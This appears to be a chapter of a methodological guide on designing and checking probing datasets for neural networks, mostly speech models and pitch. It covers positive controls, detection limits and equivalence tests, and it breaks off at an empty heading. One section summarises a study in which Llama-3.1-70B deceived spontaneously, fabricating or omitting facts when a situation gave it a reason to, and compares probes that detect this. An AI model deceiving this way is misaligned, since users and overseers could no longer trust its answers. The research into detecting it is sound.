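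## How can a dataset be made to vary enough, and at what cost?

The easiest way to even out an attribute is to discard examples of its common values. Suppose 100 of a dataset's 10,000 sentences are questions. Keeping all the questions and a random 100 of the other sentences lowers the majority-class baseline from 99% to 50%, but it doubles the sampling variance of a probe's balanced accuracy because it discards 9,800 sentences. Keeping all the sentences and giving each question 99 times the weight of a non-question also lowers the baseline to 50%, and it avoids most of the increase in variance.

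Discarding examples is an even worse option for a numerical attribute. In the earlier example of 1,000 voices on a bell curve between 100 and 300 Hz, only about 23 were in the highest sixth of the range. A flat dataset could therefore keep only about 23 voices from each sixth, or 138 in all. Their wider spread makes those 138 voices as useful as about 414 of the original ones for detecting a weak linear encoding, which is still less than half of the full 1,000. It is better to flatten the distribution during collection by looking for more very high and very low voices.

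Researchers also discard examples to hold a nuisance variable fixed. Saloev, Ballier and Pacquetet (2026), in *Probing the phon\*, representations of the Mimi codebooks*, studied Mimi, a neural audio codec (a network that compresses speech into tokens and can turn them back into sound). Mimi produces a new set of tokens every 80 milliseconds, so a sentence has more tokens when it is read slowly. To compare speakers at the same point in a sentence, they kept only the recordings with the most common length. Each of the 630 speakers had read the same two sentences, and this left 58 speakers for one sentence and 55 for the other. The excluded speakers did not cluster by dialect or gender, but those who remained all took about the same time to read the sentence, so the filtered dataset would be poor for studying speaking rate.

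### Minimal pairs

A *minimal pair* is two inputs that differ only in the attribute. English has some ready-made ones, such as "subject", which has its stress on the first syllable as a noun and on the second as a verb. Sun, McIntosh and colleagues (2026), in *Prosodic ABX*, used pairs like this to test speech models for *prosody*, the pitch, loudness and timing of speech:

1. Record one speaker saying "subject" as a noun and as a verb.
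2. Record another speaker saying it as a noun.
3. Feed all three recordings to the model and measure the distances between their activations, stretching time where necessary to line them up.
4. Count a success if the second speaker's noun is closer to the first speaker's noun than to the verb.

Chance is 50%, and the task uses no probe that could memorise the data. Sun and colleagues tested 17 models on 15 English pairs that differ in stress, 23 Japanese pairs that differ in pitch accent, and 2,310 Mandarin pairs that differ in tone. Native listeners did the same task and made more errors than even the worst model on English (29% against 26%), but fewer than the best model on Japanese (9% against 19%) and Mandarin (2% against 5%).

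Four of the 15 English pairs, including "project" and "conduct", are not minimal because the unstressed vowel also weakens, so a model could distinguish them by the vowel alone. Both listeners and models did best on pairs of this kind. A failure on this test would also be weak evidence that a model lacks the contrast. The distances depend on all the activations, and prosody may account for only a small share of the variance in those activations even if a trained probe could decode it easily.

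Where a language has no suitable pairs, researchers can make them by editing. Onda, Fukayama and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Prosody Encoding in Discrete Speech Tokens*, used a vocoder, a program that splits speech into pitch and other components and then recombines them. They raised the pitch of one word by 15% and counted how many of the word's tokens changed. They compared the edited sentence with a copy of the original put through the same vocoder, so both contained any artefacts of resynthesis. With 2,000 possible tokens from the last layer, about 13% of the word's tokens changed for HuBERT and 29% for emotion2vec, a model trained partly on emotional speech.

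They then raised the pitch of the whole sentence by 15%. The word's audio was the same as when they had edited only that word, but fewer of its tokens changed in HuBERT and two of the other three models. The difference was greater for loudness. Making a whole sentence louder changed almost none of the tokens in these three models, probably because they normalise the volume of their input. A researcher who varied only the overall volume would conclude that HuBERT's tokens don't depend on loudness, even though they change when the volume is varied word by word.

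### Factorial designs

A *factorial design* includes every combination of values of the attribute and the nuisance variables, as the evaluation-awareness study did with context and format. Vigneaux and Cole (2026), in *Probing neural audio codecs for distinctions among English nuclear tunes*, used this design to study intonation in Mimi. They described the melody on the last word of a sentence by three tones, each high or low, which gives eight tunes. Thirty people imitated the tunes while reading three sentences. With 48 model recordings, this gave 4,656 examples. Because every tune was paired with every sentence, recognising the words does not help a probe identify the tune.

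These are the accuracies of linear probes on Mimi's activations, before the codec converts them to tokens. The last column is the share of the gap between the baseline and 100% that the probes covered.

| Task | Majority-class baseline | Accuracy | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight tunes | 12.5% | 31% | 21% |
| Five groups of similar tunes | 25% | 45% | 27% |
| Rising or falling, two classes | 50% | 74–89% | 48–78% |

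The same recordings and the same codec therefore seem to show a weak or a strong encoding, depending on how finely the researcher divides the attribute. The five groups come from earlier experiments in which speakers and listeners did not reliably distinguish the tunes within a group. Three of the groups contain two tunes each. If speakers did not distinguish the tunes in each pair at all, even a perfect probe would have to guess between them, and its accuracy on the eight tunes would be 62.5%, about twice the observed 31%.

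The drawback of a factorial design is that each new property multiplies the number of combinations. Eight tunes, three sentences and two voices make 48 combinations, and adding four emotions would make 192.

### One sentence in 1,029 versions

Synthetic inputs let a researcher set the attribute to any value. Ballier, Saloev and colleagues (2026), in *Is Prosody Encoded in the Neural Audio Codec Mimi?*, made 1,029 versions of the sentence "He arrived on time" by changing only the last syllable. They varied its pitch from 100 to 490 Hz in steps of 10 Hz, its duration from 10 to 390 milliseconds in steps of 10 milliseconds, and its *glissando*, the glide in pitch within the syllable.

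Mimi describes each 80-millisecond frame with eight tokens, one from each of eight lists called codebooks. Ballier and colleagues took the 64 tokens from the eight frames around the edited syllable and looked for the five other versions whose tokens matched best. They predicted duration, pitch and glissando by taking the most common value of each among those five. This was exactly right for 92.3% of durations, 15.5% of pitches and 8.1% of glissando values. They concluded that seven of the eight codebooks correlate strongly with duration but not with pitch or glissando.

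Pitch certainly varied enough, with a standard deviation of about 115 Hz if the 40 values were equally common. But exact-match scoring treats predictions of 210 Hz and 490 Hz as equally wrong when the pitch is 200 Hz. If the errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 26 Hz, about 15.5% of predictions would be exactly right and R² would be 0.95. If the method instead predicted the exact pitch 13% of the time and a random value otherwise, it would also score 15.5%, but R² could not exceed about 0.02. The reported accuracy fits either case, so it shows only that the tokens contain some information about pitch (chance is 2.5%).

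The nearest-neighbour method also puts pitch at a disadvantage. There are 1,560 possible combinations of pitch and duration but only 1,029 versions, an average of less than one version per combination. If duration has the larger effect on the tokens, a version's five best matches will mostly share its duration, so most of them must differ from it in pitch, however precisely the tokens encode pitch. And the method treats any two different tokens as equally unlike, even if they stand for almost identical sounds.

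The 92.3% score for duration has a different problem, because the classifier may have learned a pattern that applies to only one sentence. Everything before the last syllable is the same in every version, so the syllable's exact duration determines where it ends within a frame, and that affects the tokens. Ballier and colleagues acknowledge that a longer syllable produces more tokens, but the number of tokens alone can't explain the score, because 390 milliseconds is only about five frames. Guessing the exact duration from the number of frames would be right at most about 15% of the time.

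Saloev and colleagues give good reason to doubt that token patterns in Mimi carry over between sentences. They compared the tokens that the first codebook assigned to the same speech sound in two sentences, using a measure that is 0 for identical distributions and 0.69 for distributions with no overlap. The average was 0.61, compared with 0.14 when they shuffled the tokens between the sentences.

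The glissando score is harder still to interpret, because the paper does not give the number of glissando classes, so the score can't be compared with chance. Vigneaux and Cole's results on rising and falling tunes are better evidence about pitch, and they show that Mimi does encode large differences. The resynthesised versions would be more informative if the score were in hertz, if they covered several sentences and voices, and if the test used sentences absent from the training data.

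### Comparing pitch with other attributes

The amount of variation in each attribute also matters when researchers compare several attributes to see which one a network encodes best. In *Bringing Interpretability to Neural Audio Codecs*, Sadok, Hauret and Bavu (2025) estimated the mutual information between the tokens of another codec, SpeechTokenizer, and three attributes of speech. They found little mutual information for pitch compared with speaker identity and linguistic content, and suggested that pitch is probably the hardest of the three to decode.

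Most of their analysis used the "test-clean" part of LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, and they name no other recordings for the mutual information. They do not report the overall spread of pitch, but for one vowel they report that the pitches associated with a single token had a standard deviation of about 40 Hz. The spread across all tokens of that vowel cannot be much smaller than the average spread within a token, so it was probably at least 40 Hz. A lack of pitch variation therefore probably doesn't explain the low estimate.

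Comparing the attributes in bits is a more serious problem, because they have different entropies. Elsewhere in the study, Sadok and colleagues used 24 speakers and 100 classes of content. A perfect encoding carries 4.6 bits about 24 equally common speakers and 6.6 bits about 100 equally common classes. In the earlier pitch example, a direction with 10 Hz of noise carried only 2.35 bits about pitch when the voices had a spread of 50 Hz, even though a probe could predict pitch from it with an R² of 0.96. A network that encoded all three attributes very well could therefore still appear to encode pitch the least.

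Their estimator makes such differences larger. It is called CLUB, and it aims for an upper bound on mutual information. When pitch and noise follow normal distributions, the bound works out as

CLUB = σA² / σn² nats

With 10 Hz of noise, this estimate is 36 bits for a spread of 50 Hz and 0.36 bits for a spread of 5 Hz. The true figures are 2.35 and 0.16 bits. Unnormalised estimates like this one cannot rank attributes that differ in entropy or spread.

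Sadok and colleagues' own results show that pitch can be recovered from SpeechTokenizer's tokens. They trained a network to predict pitch from whole sequences of tokens, and its average error was 6.48, presumably in hertz, compared with 4.60 for the same kind of network using a detailed spectrogram. The mutual information estimates covered one codebook at a time, so they would miss anything that only becomes clear from several codebooks or a longer stretch of speech.

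Lee, Feng and colleagues (2026) made a more careful comparison in *Probing Neural Audio Codecs with Speaker Traits and Speech Characteristics*. They reconstructed speech from the first few codebooks of 17 codecs, then checked whether existing classifiers made the same decision about the reconstruction as about the original. They corrected this agreement for chance. To measure each attribute against its own best score, they recorded how many codebooks it took to reach 90% of the agreement obtained with all the codebooks.

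The classifiers were more accurate for some attributes than others, and some attributes had more uneven classes. To account for this, Lee and colleagues sorted the decisions on the original audio into four groups, by whether they were correct and whether they named a common class. They then weighted the examples so that each group's share was the same across attributes. Sex needed the fewest codebooks, and age group and voice quality needed the most.

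Weighting does not make the distinctions equally fine, though. The sex classifier separated two classes that usually differ a great deal in pitch, while the accent classifier separated 16. The recordings for different attributes also came from different collections. The ranking therefore partly reflects how hard these particular distinctions are to hear.

### Cutting prosody into levels

Another approach is to divide a numerical attribute into a few levels. Chiu, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations*, probed 11 speech models for pitch, tempo and energy, each labelled high, normal or low. At each model's best layer, validation accuracy was 92% to 94% for pitch, 85% to 88% for tempo and 67% to 73% for energy.

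The levels came from the TextrolSpeech collection. *TextrolSpeech* (Ji, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) bases them on the overall distribution of the data and mentions no separate thresholds for men and women, so "high" pitch probably means a woman's voice in most cases. In the earlier recordings of men and women, cutting pitch into equal thirds would put two-thirds of the men in the lowest class and two-thirds of the women in the highest. A probe that detected only sex would be right 67% of the time, twice the 33% baseline.

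Chiu and colleagues also probed five networks trained only to recognise speakers. These networks scored 84% to 86% for pitch, less than 11 points below the speech models, but only 67% to 69% for tempo. Much of the pitch score could therefore come from recognising the type of voice, or even the individual speaker, since the same speakers could appear in both the training and validation sets. The lower scores for energy fit Onda and colleagues' finding that several of the speech models respond little to overall volume.

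Chiu and colleagues point out that three levels are coarse and may understate how richly the models encode prosody. Their final test set also had only 200 recordings, so an accuracy of 93% has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. Most of the differences between the models on pitch fall within that margin.

Other collections define pitch levels differently. *Scaling Rich Style-Prompted Text-to-Speech Datasets* (2025) sets separate pitch thresholds for men and women, so a voice at 160 Hz counts as high for a man and medium for a woman. *Kanade* (2026) normalises the logarithm of pitch within each recording, which removes differences between speakers and leaves only rises and falls. Both methods reduce the influence of sex, but they also change the attribute from pitch to relative pitch.

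*LibriTTS-P* (2024) sets five levels by percentile and labels the middle 40% of recordings "normal", so always answering "normal" would score 40%. Percentile levels don't show how widely pitch varies. If every voice were between 115 and 125 Hz, the five classes would have the same sizes and the same entropy, 2.12 bits, as if the voices ranged from 80 to 300 Hz. A researcher who uses levels should also report the thresholds in hertz.

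### Widening one attribute can shift another

Adding new kinds of recording can widen an attribute's range, but they usually differ in other ways too. In the same recordings, adding the women's voices to the men's raises the spread of pitch from 20 to 49 Hz, but the whole increase comes from the difference between the sexes.

TextrolSpeech has the same problem with emotion. Ji and colleagues started from two large collections with little emotional speech and added 42,909 recordings from five emotional ones. They labelled recordings without emotional content "neutral", and the added recordings make up 18% of the total, so always answering "neutral" would be right at least 82% of the time. A probe could also do well by recognising which collection a recording came from. Chiu and colleagues' validation accuracies of 92% to 96% for emotion are therefore less impressive. Testing only within the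 emotional collections would remove most of this problem.

### Varying prompts for a language model

With text, a researcher can ask another language model to write examples to order. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, wanted probes that detect when a conversation could lead to serious harm. When they simply asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, it relied too much on certain words. They therefore built the dataset in steps:

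1. GPT-4o wrote pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, with the same topic and the same kind of people.
2. For each pair of situations it wrote a pair of messages, with instructions to make them as similar as possible. The instructions also set the language, length, tone and style.
3. It rated every message from 1 to 10 for stakes. McKenzie and colleagues removed those with ratings from 4 to 7 or a low confidence, and some that contained especially revealing words.

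The resulting dataset had 8,000 messages in English, French, German and Hindi, each about 20 to 200 words long. The tone was casual, polite, angry or vulnerable, and the styles included questions, third-person statements and instructions to a chatbot. McKenzie and colleagues then trained probes on one language, length, tone or style and tested them on the others, and found that the switch had no significant effect on accuracy. A probe that had learned to detect anger, for example, would have failed on the casual messages.

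Individual words still often gave away the label. A classifier given only the list of words in each message was 88.9% accurate on the training data, helped by words like "crisis" and "emergency" in high-stakes messages and "minor" and "delightful" in low-stakes ones. Some of this is unavoidable, because a crisis usually is high-stakes. But the probe also labelled a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, and the label changed when the word "emergency" was removed.

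Removing the ambiguous messages also makes the task easier. Suppose Z follows a numerical attribute with noise as large as the attribute's spread, so R² is 0.5. A probe that uses Z to judge whether the value is above average is right 75% of the time. If the researcher discards the middle 40% of examples, the probe's accuracy rises to 85% with no change in the network. Discarding them is acceptable for testing whether an encoding exists, but the score overstates how well the probe would do on ordinary inputs.

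On new messages from the same generator, the probes for Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC above 0.99. Their average AUROC was 0.916 on six outside datasets, which included medical conversations and social media posts. GPT-4o labelled these datasets too, and McKenzie and colleagues again removed ambiguous cases and balanced the classes. The word classifier did much worse than the probes on the outside data, so the probes had learned more than vocabulary. Adding as few as 32 examples from the outside datasets to the training data noticeably improved the probes.

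### Unnatural inputs

Editing one attribute on its own can produce inputs that never occur naturally. At 100 Hz, one cycle of the voice takes 10 milliseconds, so the shortest syllables in Ballier and colleagues' data would contain only one cycle. A listener could not hear a clear pitch in so short a sound, so a codec that failed to encode it would be missing nothing. Raising a man's voice to 490 Hz without changing anything else also creates a combination that is rare in real speech. The edit is meant to separate properties that normally go together, but the network may respond to the unusual combination instead of the pitch.

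An edit may also imitate a natural difference imperfectly. Besides changing pitch, Onda and colleagues imitated a change of speaker by altering the apparent length of the speaker's vocal tract. This edit changed notably few of the tokens from ContentVec, a version of HuBERT designed to ignore who is speaking. But when different people read the same sentences, ContentVec's tokens differed about as much as HuBERT's in all but the last two layers. ContentVec had been trained with a very similar artificial change, so the edit mostly tested whether that training had worked.

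Checking some natural examples shows how far the artificial ones can be trusted. Sun and colleagues repeated their test with synthetic voices and compared each layer's score with its score on natural speech. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.93 for both Japanese and Mandarin. For English, the correlation was 0.50 with one synthesiser and 0.85 with another. Choosing each model's best layer from synthetic speech typically raised the error on natural speech by less than 0.1 percentage points in Japanese and Mandarin, and by 0.5 to 0.8 points in English. Synthetic speech was less reliable for ranking the models, except in Japanese.

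### Attributes that cannot be set

Researchers cannot make a language model deceive of its own accord, so most studies of deception tell it to deceive. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, tested how well instructed deception stands in for spontaneous deception, using Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each prompt described a situation, gave the model a fact and asked about it. In the instructed set, the prompt also told the model to be honest, to make something up or to leave something out, and this instruction determined the label. In the spontaneous set, the situation gave the model a reason to deceive, but the prompt contained no such instruction, and another language model judged whether the response was honest.

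| Probe trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.00 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.98 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.93 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.89 |

The perfect score in the first row is weak evidence about deception, because the order to deceive always accompanies the label and a probe could simply detect the order. The last row is more informative, since the spontaneous prompts contain no such order. The fall from 1.00 to 0.89 looks large, but most of it comes from the test set. Even a probe trained on spontaneous examples reached only 0.93 there, partly because the judge's labels contain mistakes. (On a sample of 120 responses, the judge agreed with a person 85% of the time about fabrication and 82% about omission.)

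Instructed examples were a much worse substitute for spontaneous ones when the probe had to identify the type of deception. A probe trained on instructed examples correctly labelled 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions, compared with 93% and 77% for a probe trained on spontaneous examples.

However, spontaneous examples are hard to collect. Luikham's model often left things out when it had a reason to, but it seldom made things up, and the percentages reported for one experiment imply that it used only 29 fabrications. Luikham also planned to include distortion, but had difficulty getting the model to distort things without being told to. When spontaneous examples are this scarce, they are usually more useful in the test set than in the training set, because without them a researcher cannot tell whether a probe trained on instructed deception also works on spontaneous deception.

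## How should a dataset be checked before concluding that an attribute is or is not encoded?

A researcher can find most of the problems described so far before looking at a single probe score. The following order works well, because each check can change the ones after it:

1. State the claim: the attribute, the layer, the kind of probe, the range of A, and the weakest encoding that would matter.
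2. Plot A and report its spread or entropy.
3. Measure how much variation in A remains when the nuisance variables are fixed.
4. Count the independent examples in each part of the range.
5. Estimate the floor and the ceiling.
6. Run a positive control.
7. Find the detection limit.
8. Read the probe score.

Leaving the score until last also makes it harder to adjust the rules to suit the result. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) studied whether language models' explanations of their answers reuse the computation that produced those answers. Eftekharizadeh developed the methods on one part of the data, settled the remaining choices on a second, and analysed a third only once.

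### The first five steps on an invented dataset

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether layer 12 of a speech network encodes pitch. The probing dataset has 4,000 clips from 100 men and 100 women, with 20 clips from each person. Software measured the pitch of every clip, with random errors of about 5 Hz.

The claim is that a linear probe can recover pitch from layer 12, beyond what can be predicted from the speaker's sex, for adult voices between 80 and 300 Hz. The researcher decides that an encoding with more than 40 Hz of noise would be too weak to matter. With 40 Hz of noise, using the activations to rank two voices of the same sex by pitch would give the right order about 65% of the time.

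A histogram of the labels peaks at 120 Hz for the men and at 210 Hz for the women, and the overall standard deviation is 49 Hz. Only about 50 clips, from about a dozen women, are above 250 Hz, so the researcher narrows the claim to voices between 80 and 250 Hz.

Within each sex, the standard deviation of the labels is 21 Hz, so 17% of the variance remains after accounting for sex. The main analysis will use this remaining variance, so the probe has to predict how far each clip is above or below the average for the speaker's sex.

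If differences between speakers account for 75% of the variance in pitch within each sex and 30% of the noise, the 4,000 clips are equivalent to about 760 independent ones.

For pitch as a whole, sex alone gives a floor of 0.83, and the label errors set a ceiling of 0.99. For pitch within each sex, the floor is 0 and the ceiling is 400/425 = 0.94, because the true spread is 20 Hz. An encoding with 40 Hz of noise would allow an R² of

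0.94 × 400 / (400 + 1,600) = 0.19

This is the *smallest effect of interest*, the weakest result that would still matter. The steps so far used only the labels and basic facts about the recordings. The next three tests check whether the method could detect an effect that small.

### Probing for an attribute known to be encoded

A **positive control** is a test on an attribute that the network is known to encode, using the same examples, layer and type of probe. Suppose earlier experiments showed that layer 12 encodes speaking rate. The researcher probes the 4,000 clips for speaking rate and gets an R² of 0.62. This result rules out many basic errors, such as activations paired with the wrong labels. If the score had been near zero, a low score for pitch would not have been evidence that the layer fails to encode pitch.

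A control can fail because of where the researcher measures. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* gives an example from OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open language model. The study tested whether the direction associated with refusing a request lies within a small set of directions associated with moral content. As a control, it left out each moral direction in turn and measured how much of that direction lay within the others. At the token just before the model's reply, the result was 0.40 to 0.47, below the 0.557 that random directions could reach. A low figure for refusal at that token would therefore not have shown that refusal is separate from moral content. The activations there varied mainly along about 15 directions, too few for the test to work.

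The control can also be flawed. Zhang and Yao (2026), in *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back*, analysed electrical recordings of brain activity (EEG) from 31 people listening to music. One control tested for a response in the first 300 milliseconds after a sound began, and it failed. The response in these recordings peaked at 452 milliseconds, and a corrected control detected it clearly. The original rule would have discarded usable data. In a second dataset, of skin responses from 94 people, nobody passed both controls, so Zhang and Yao withdrew the dataset instead of reporting its results as negative.

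A strong positive control shows only that the method can find strong encodings. Detecting speaking rate at 0.62 is little evidence that the probe would detect pitch at 0.19, so the best control is an attribute about as hard to detect as the one in question.

### Predicting the attribute from the raw input

In the second test, the researcher leaves out the network and trains a separate model to predict pitch from the audio of the same clips, with the same division into training and test speakers. If this model reaches an R² of 0.88 within each sex, close to the ceiling of 0.94, then the labels match the recordings, and the clips are varied and numerous enough for at least one model to learn pitch from them. A score near zero would point to wrong labels, too little variation or too few clips.

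This test works less well when the input only names something. The name of a shirt does not contain its price, so a language model would need to have learned the price or be able to infer it. In such cases, the researcher can ask the model directly. *Response Uncertainty and Probe Modeling* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) begins with a case like this. A probe learned nothing about the prices of fashion products on Amazon from a language model's activations, and GPT-4 gave highly inconsistent answers when asked for the prices.

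They then used Gurnee and Tegmark's datasets of places and dates. They asked six models the same question about each example, typically 20 times, sorted the examples by how much the answers varied, and trained separate probes on successive segments of the sorted examples. For Llama 3.1 8B and the death years of historical figures, the rank correlation between the variability of the answers and the probes' R² was −0.98. Part of this correlation could arise because the death years vary more widely in some segments than in others.

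When a probe fails but the network still gives consistent, correct answers, those answers suggest that the information is somewhere in the network and that the researcher chose the wrong layer or too simple a probe.

### Adding a signal of known strength

The third test measures the **detection limit**, the weakest encoding that a given dataset and probe would find with a stated probability, here 80%. The researcher plants an artificial encoding of pitch in the activations and records how often the analysis finds it:

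1. Shuffle the pitch labels among speakers of the same sex, keeping each speaker's 20 labels together. This breaks any real link with the activations but preserves the similarity between clips from one person.
2. Pick a random direction in the activations. For each clip, add c times the difference between its shuffled pitch and the average for that sex.
3. Run the whole analysis, including the choice of regularisation and the rule for declaring a detection.
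4. Repeat this a few hundred times at each strength, with new shuffles and directions.

To plant an encoding from which the best linear probe could reach an R² of q, set

c = (s/σ) √(q / (1 − q))

where σ is the standard deviation of the labels within each sex, and s is the standard deviation of the activations along the chosen direction after removing whatever the other activations can predict. Without that adjustment, the probe could use the other activations to cancel some of the noise, and the signal would be stronger than intended.

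Suppose the results are as follows:

| R² of the best possible probe | Average score of the trained probe | Share of runs with a detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.01 | 5% |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 16% |
| 0.06 | 0.04 | 50% |
| 0.10 | 0.07 | 84% |
| 0.19 | 0.15 | 100% |

The detection limit is about 0.10, well below the smallest effect of interest. It corresponds to an encoding with 58 Hz of noise. The power formula for 760 independent clips gives a limit of 0.01, which is too low because the formula holds only if the researcher already knows which direction to read.

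Zhang and Yao found a similar discrepancy. They tested whether each listener's ratings of about 30 music excerpts could be predicted from that listener's EEG. Only 9 of 248 tests were significant, fewer than the 12.4 expected by chance, and the method had passed its positive control for 29 of the 31 listeners. But when they added associations of known strength to simulated data with the same correlations between measurements, the method found a correlation of 0.40 only 10% to 13% of the time. Finding it 80% of the time would have required 314 ratings per person, whereas the formula for a known direction gives 47. They drew no conclusion about individual listeners, and warned that a null result can be uninformative even when the method passes its positive controls.

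The first row of the table, with no added signal, is as important as the others. In *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information*, Liang, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested whether an image classifier's internal signals about how it routes its computation help a probe predict the classifier's mistakes, beyond what its output already reveals. To create a case where these signals could add no information, they replaced the real record of mistakes with a random one that depended only on the classifier's confidence. A probe with a hidden layer still seemed to benefit from the routing signals in 308 of 600 tests.

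The false alarms occurred because the training software used accuracy to decide when to stop, while the comparison used cross-entropy. Using cross-entropy for both eliminated them, but the corrected comparison missed a planted signal of about 0.005 nats in all 20 runs in each of two settings. A different test, which compared the real result with results from suitably reshuffled routing signals, detected the planted signal in 11 of the 20 runs in one setting and 10 of the 20 in the other. A low false-alarm rate therefore does not show that a method is sensitive.

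A detection limit applies only to the type of signal that the researcher planted. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) planted a linear signal in its descriptions of partly trained networks. The real descriptions had a strength of 0.092, but detection became reliable at 0.710, so the study makes no claim about weaker signals. In the pitch example, the limit likewise covers an encoding along a single direction, not a nonlinear one.

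Planting the signal during the network's training is more realistic but takes more compute. Braun plans to do this for contamination, by training models on benchmark questions and finding how many times a model must see a question before a probe can detect the contamination. If the number is large, Braun would publish this detection limit as the main result.

### How much variation is enough?

There is no minimum spread or entropy that suits every study. Suppose the detection limit is an R² of L, the weakest encoding that matters has noise σn, and the labels have no errors. The spread of the attribute must then be at least

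σA ≥ σn √(L / (1 − L))

When L is 0.10, the minimum spread is a third of σn. A researcher who cares only about encodings with noise up to 10 Hz needs a spread of about 3 Hz. For noise of 40 Hz the minimum is 13 Hz, and for 100 Hz it is 33 Hz. The spread of 20 Hz within each sex is therefore enough for noise of 10 or 40 Hz, but not for 100 Hz. L also changes with the number of examples and the type of probe, so a spread that is large enough in one study may be far too small in another.

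*Data Checklist* proposed in 2024 testing datasets the way programmers test small units of software. Each test estimates how much usable information some part of the input provides about the label, and compares the estimate with a fixed threshold of 0.01 bits. The ten tests form five pairs of opposites. One pair checks whether the input provides any usable information. The other four concern a chosen feature, such as length. They check whether the feature is informative, whether the input is informative without it, whether the rest of the input adds information beyond the feature, and whether the feature adds information beyond the rest of the input.

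These tests are a convenient way to find shortcuts. In SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second follows from the first, the words shared by the two sentences provided 0.289 of the 0.969 usable bits. In a set of tweets labelled for hate speech, a list of offensive words provided 0.563 of 0.649 bits. For pairs of Reddit comments labelled by which one readers preferred, their difference in length provided 0.066 of 0.117 bits. Word rarity counted as uninformative across all the pairs, at only 0.006 bits, but it passed the threshold in some specialist forums, such as one for science questions.

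For probing, *Data Checklist* covers roughly the third and fifth steps of the procedure. It examines inputs and labels, not a network's activations, and has no positive controls, power calculations or detection limits. Its tolerance of 0.01 bits would mislead when the label is rare. The noisy activation from the earlier example, which is right for 90% of sentences, provides 0.0025 bits when 0.1% of sentences are questions, so it would count as having no usable information. The paper allows other tolerances, and a researcher could set one from a measured detection limit.

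### When a null result supports absence

The researcher can now look at the probe's R², which is 0.83 for pitch as a whole. Knowing only the speaker's sex gives exactly the same score. For pitch within each sex, the R² is 0.02, and resampling whole speakers gives a 90% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.07.

A probe score that does not differ significantly from zero is not enough to show that the attribute is absent. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains the usual solution, an *equivalence test*. The researcher chooses the smallest effect of interest before seeing the data, then checks whether a 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the range of effects too small to matter. For a probe score, only the upper end of the interval matters, and that end is a 95% upper confidence bound.

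In the example the upper bound is 0.07. The best possible linear probe would score 0.19, but a probe trained on these clips averaged only 0.15 when the researcher planted an encoding of that strength, so 0.15 is the right comparison. The bound is below 0.15, so the null result supports absence. The planted signals also show which encodings the result excludes, since an average score of 0.07 corresponds to an encoding with 58 Hz of noise.

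For adult voices between 80 and 250 Hz, the conclusion is then that layer 12 does not encode pitch, beyond what the speaker's sex predicts, in a form that a linear probe can read with less than about 58 Hz of noise. Another layer might encode pitch this precisely, and so might layer 12 in a nonlinear form. An equivalence test also cannot show that an effect is exactly zero.

The same score of 0.02 would have been uninformative if the true pitches within each sex had a spread of only 5 Hz. An encoding with 40 Hz of noise would then allow an R² of at most 0.008, far below the detection limit.

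Researchers who did not choose a smallest effect of interest in advance can still report which effect sizes their data rule out. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of language models as graders, calls these limits exclusion bounds and does not treat them as proof of equivalence. It called one result inconclusive because its bound, ±0.427, was too wide. It also reports the smallest effect it could detect with 80% power, calculated as 2.8 times the standard error. This calculation is useful when planting signals is impractical, but it does not account for a trained probe scoring below the best possible one.

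A bound on an effect's size also depends on counting independent examples correctly. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that any effect is smaller than 0.4 standard deviations. Its design could detect effects of 0.335 standard deviations if all 195 test items were independent. But the items came from 75 prompts, and using 75 as the sample size raises the detectable effect to about 0.54. The paper reports that its bound does not hold comfortably when prompts are the unit of analysis.

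One of the better-supported null results comes from *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026), which tested whether language models can report changes to their own computation. The study altered the activations of eight models and asked them whether anything had changed. Over 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered runs, the AUROC was 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance, and an equivalence test put it below 0.5015. A model trained to report such changes scored almost 1.0 on the same test. Linear probes on the activations detected the alterations with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another, so the activations of those two models did contain information about the alterations.

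Even so, the null result applies only to the yes-or-no answers. One model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave the same answer every time, so the AUROC of those answers is exactly 0.5. But its confidence in that answer varied, and separated altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.647.

### The possible verdicts

The conclusion depends on the score's interval, the floor and the sensitivity tests. In this table, the *bar* is the average score that a trained probe reaches when the encoding is just strong enough to matter. The example intervals are for pitch within each sex, where the floor is 0 and the bar is 0.15.

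| 90% interval for the score | Example | Sensitivity tests | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely above the floor and the bar | 0.20 to 0.30 | Not essential | Encoded |
| Above the floor, but extends across the bar | 0.08 to 0.18 | Not essential | Encoded, but perhaps too weakly to matter |
| Above the floor and below the bar | 0.02 to 0.12 | Passed | Encoded, but too weakly to matter |
| Includes the floor and stays below the bar | −0.03 to 0.07 | Passed | Not encoded above the stated strength |
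| Includes the floor and extends above the bar | −0.08 to 0.18 | Passed or failed | The dataset cannot tell |
| Includes the floor | Any | Failed | The dataset cannot tell |

An attribute can be called encoded only if the floor or the design of the dataset accounts for the known nuisance variables. If the floor is estimated, the interval should be for the difference between the score and the floor. A positive result needs the test with no added signal, which revealed the false alarms in Liang and colleagues' comparison. It does not need a positive control, because finding the attribute already shows that the method can find it.

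Eftekharizadeh is stricter about negative results and allows only the verdict "not established" for the particular intervention, location, strength and outcome tested. The study tests whether a model *uses* information, which it could do in many ways, and no single test covers them all. A claim about one layer and one type of probe is much narrower, so an upper bound can support a firmer conclusion.

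### A control that failed at first

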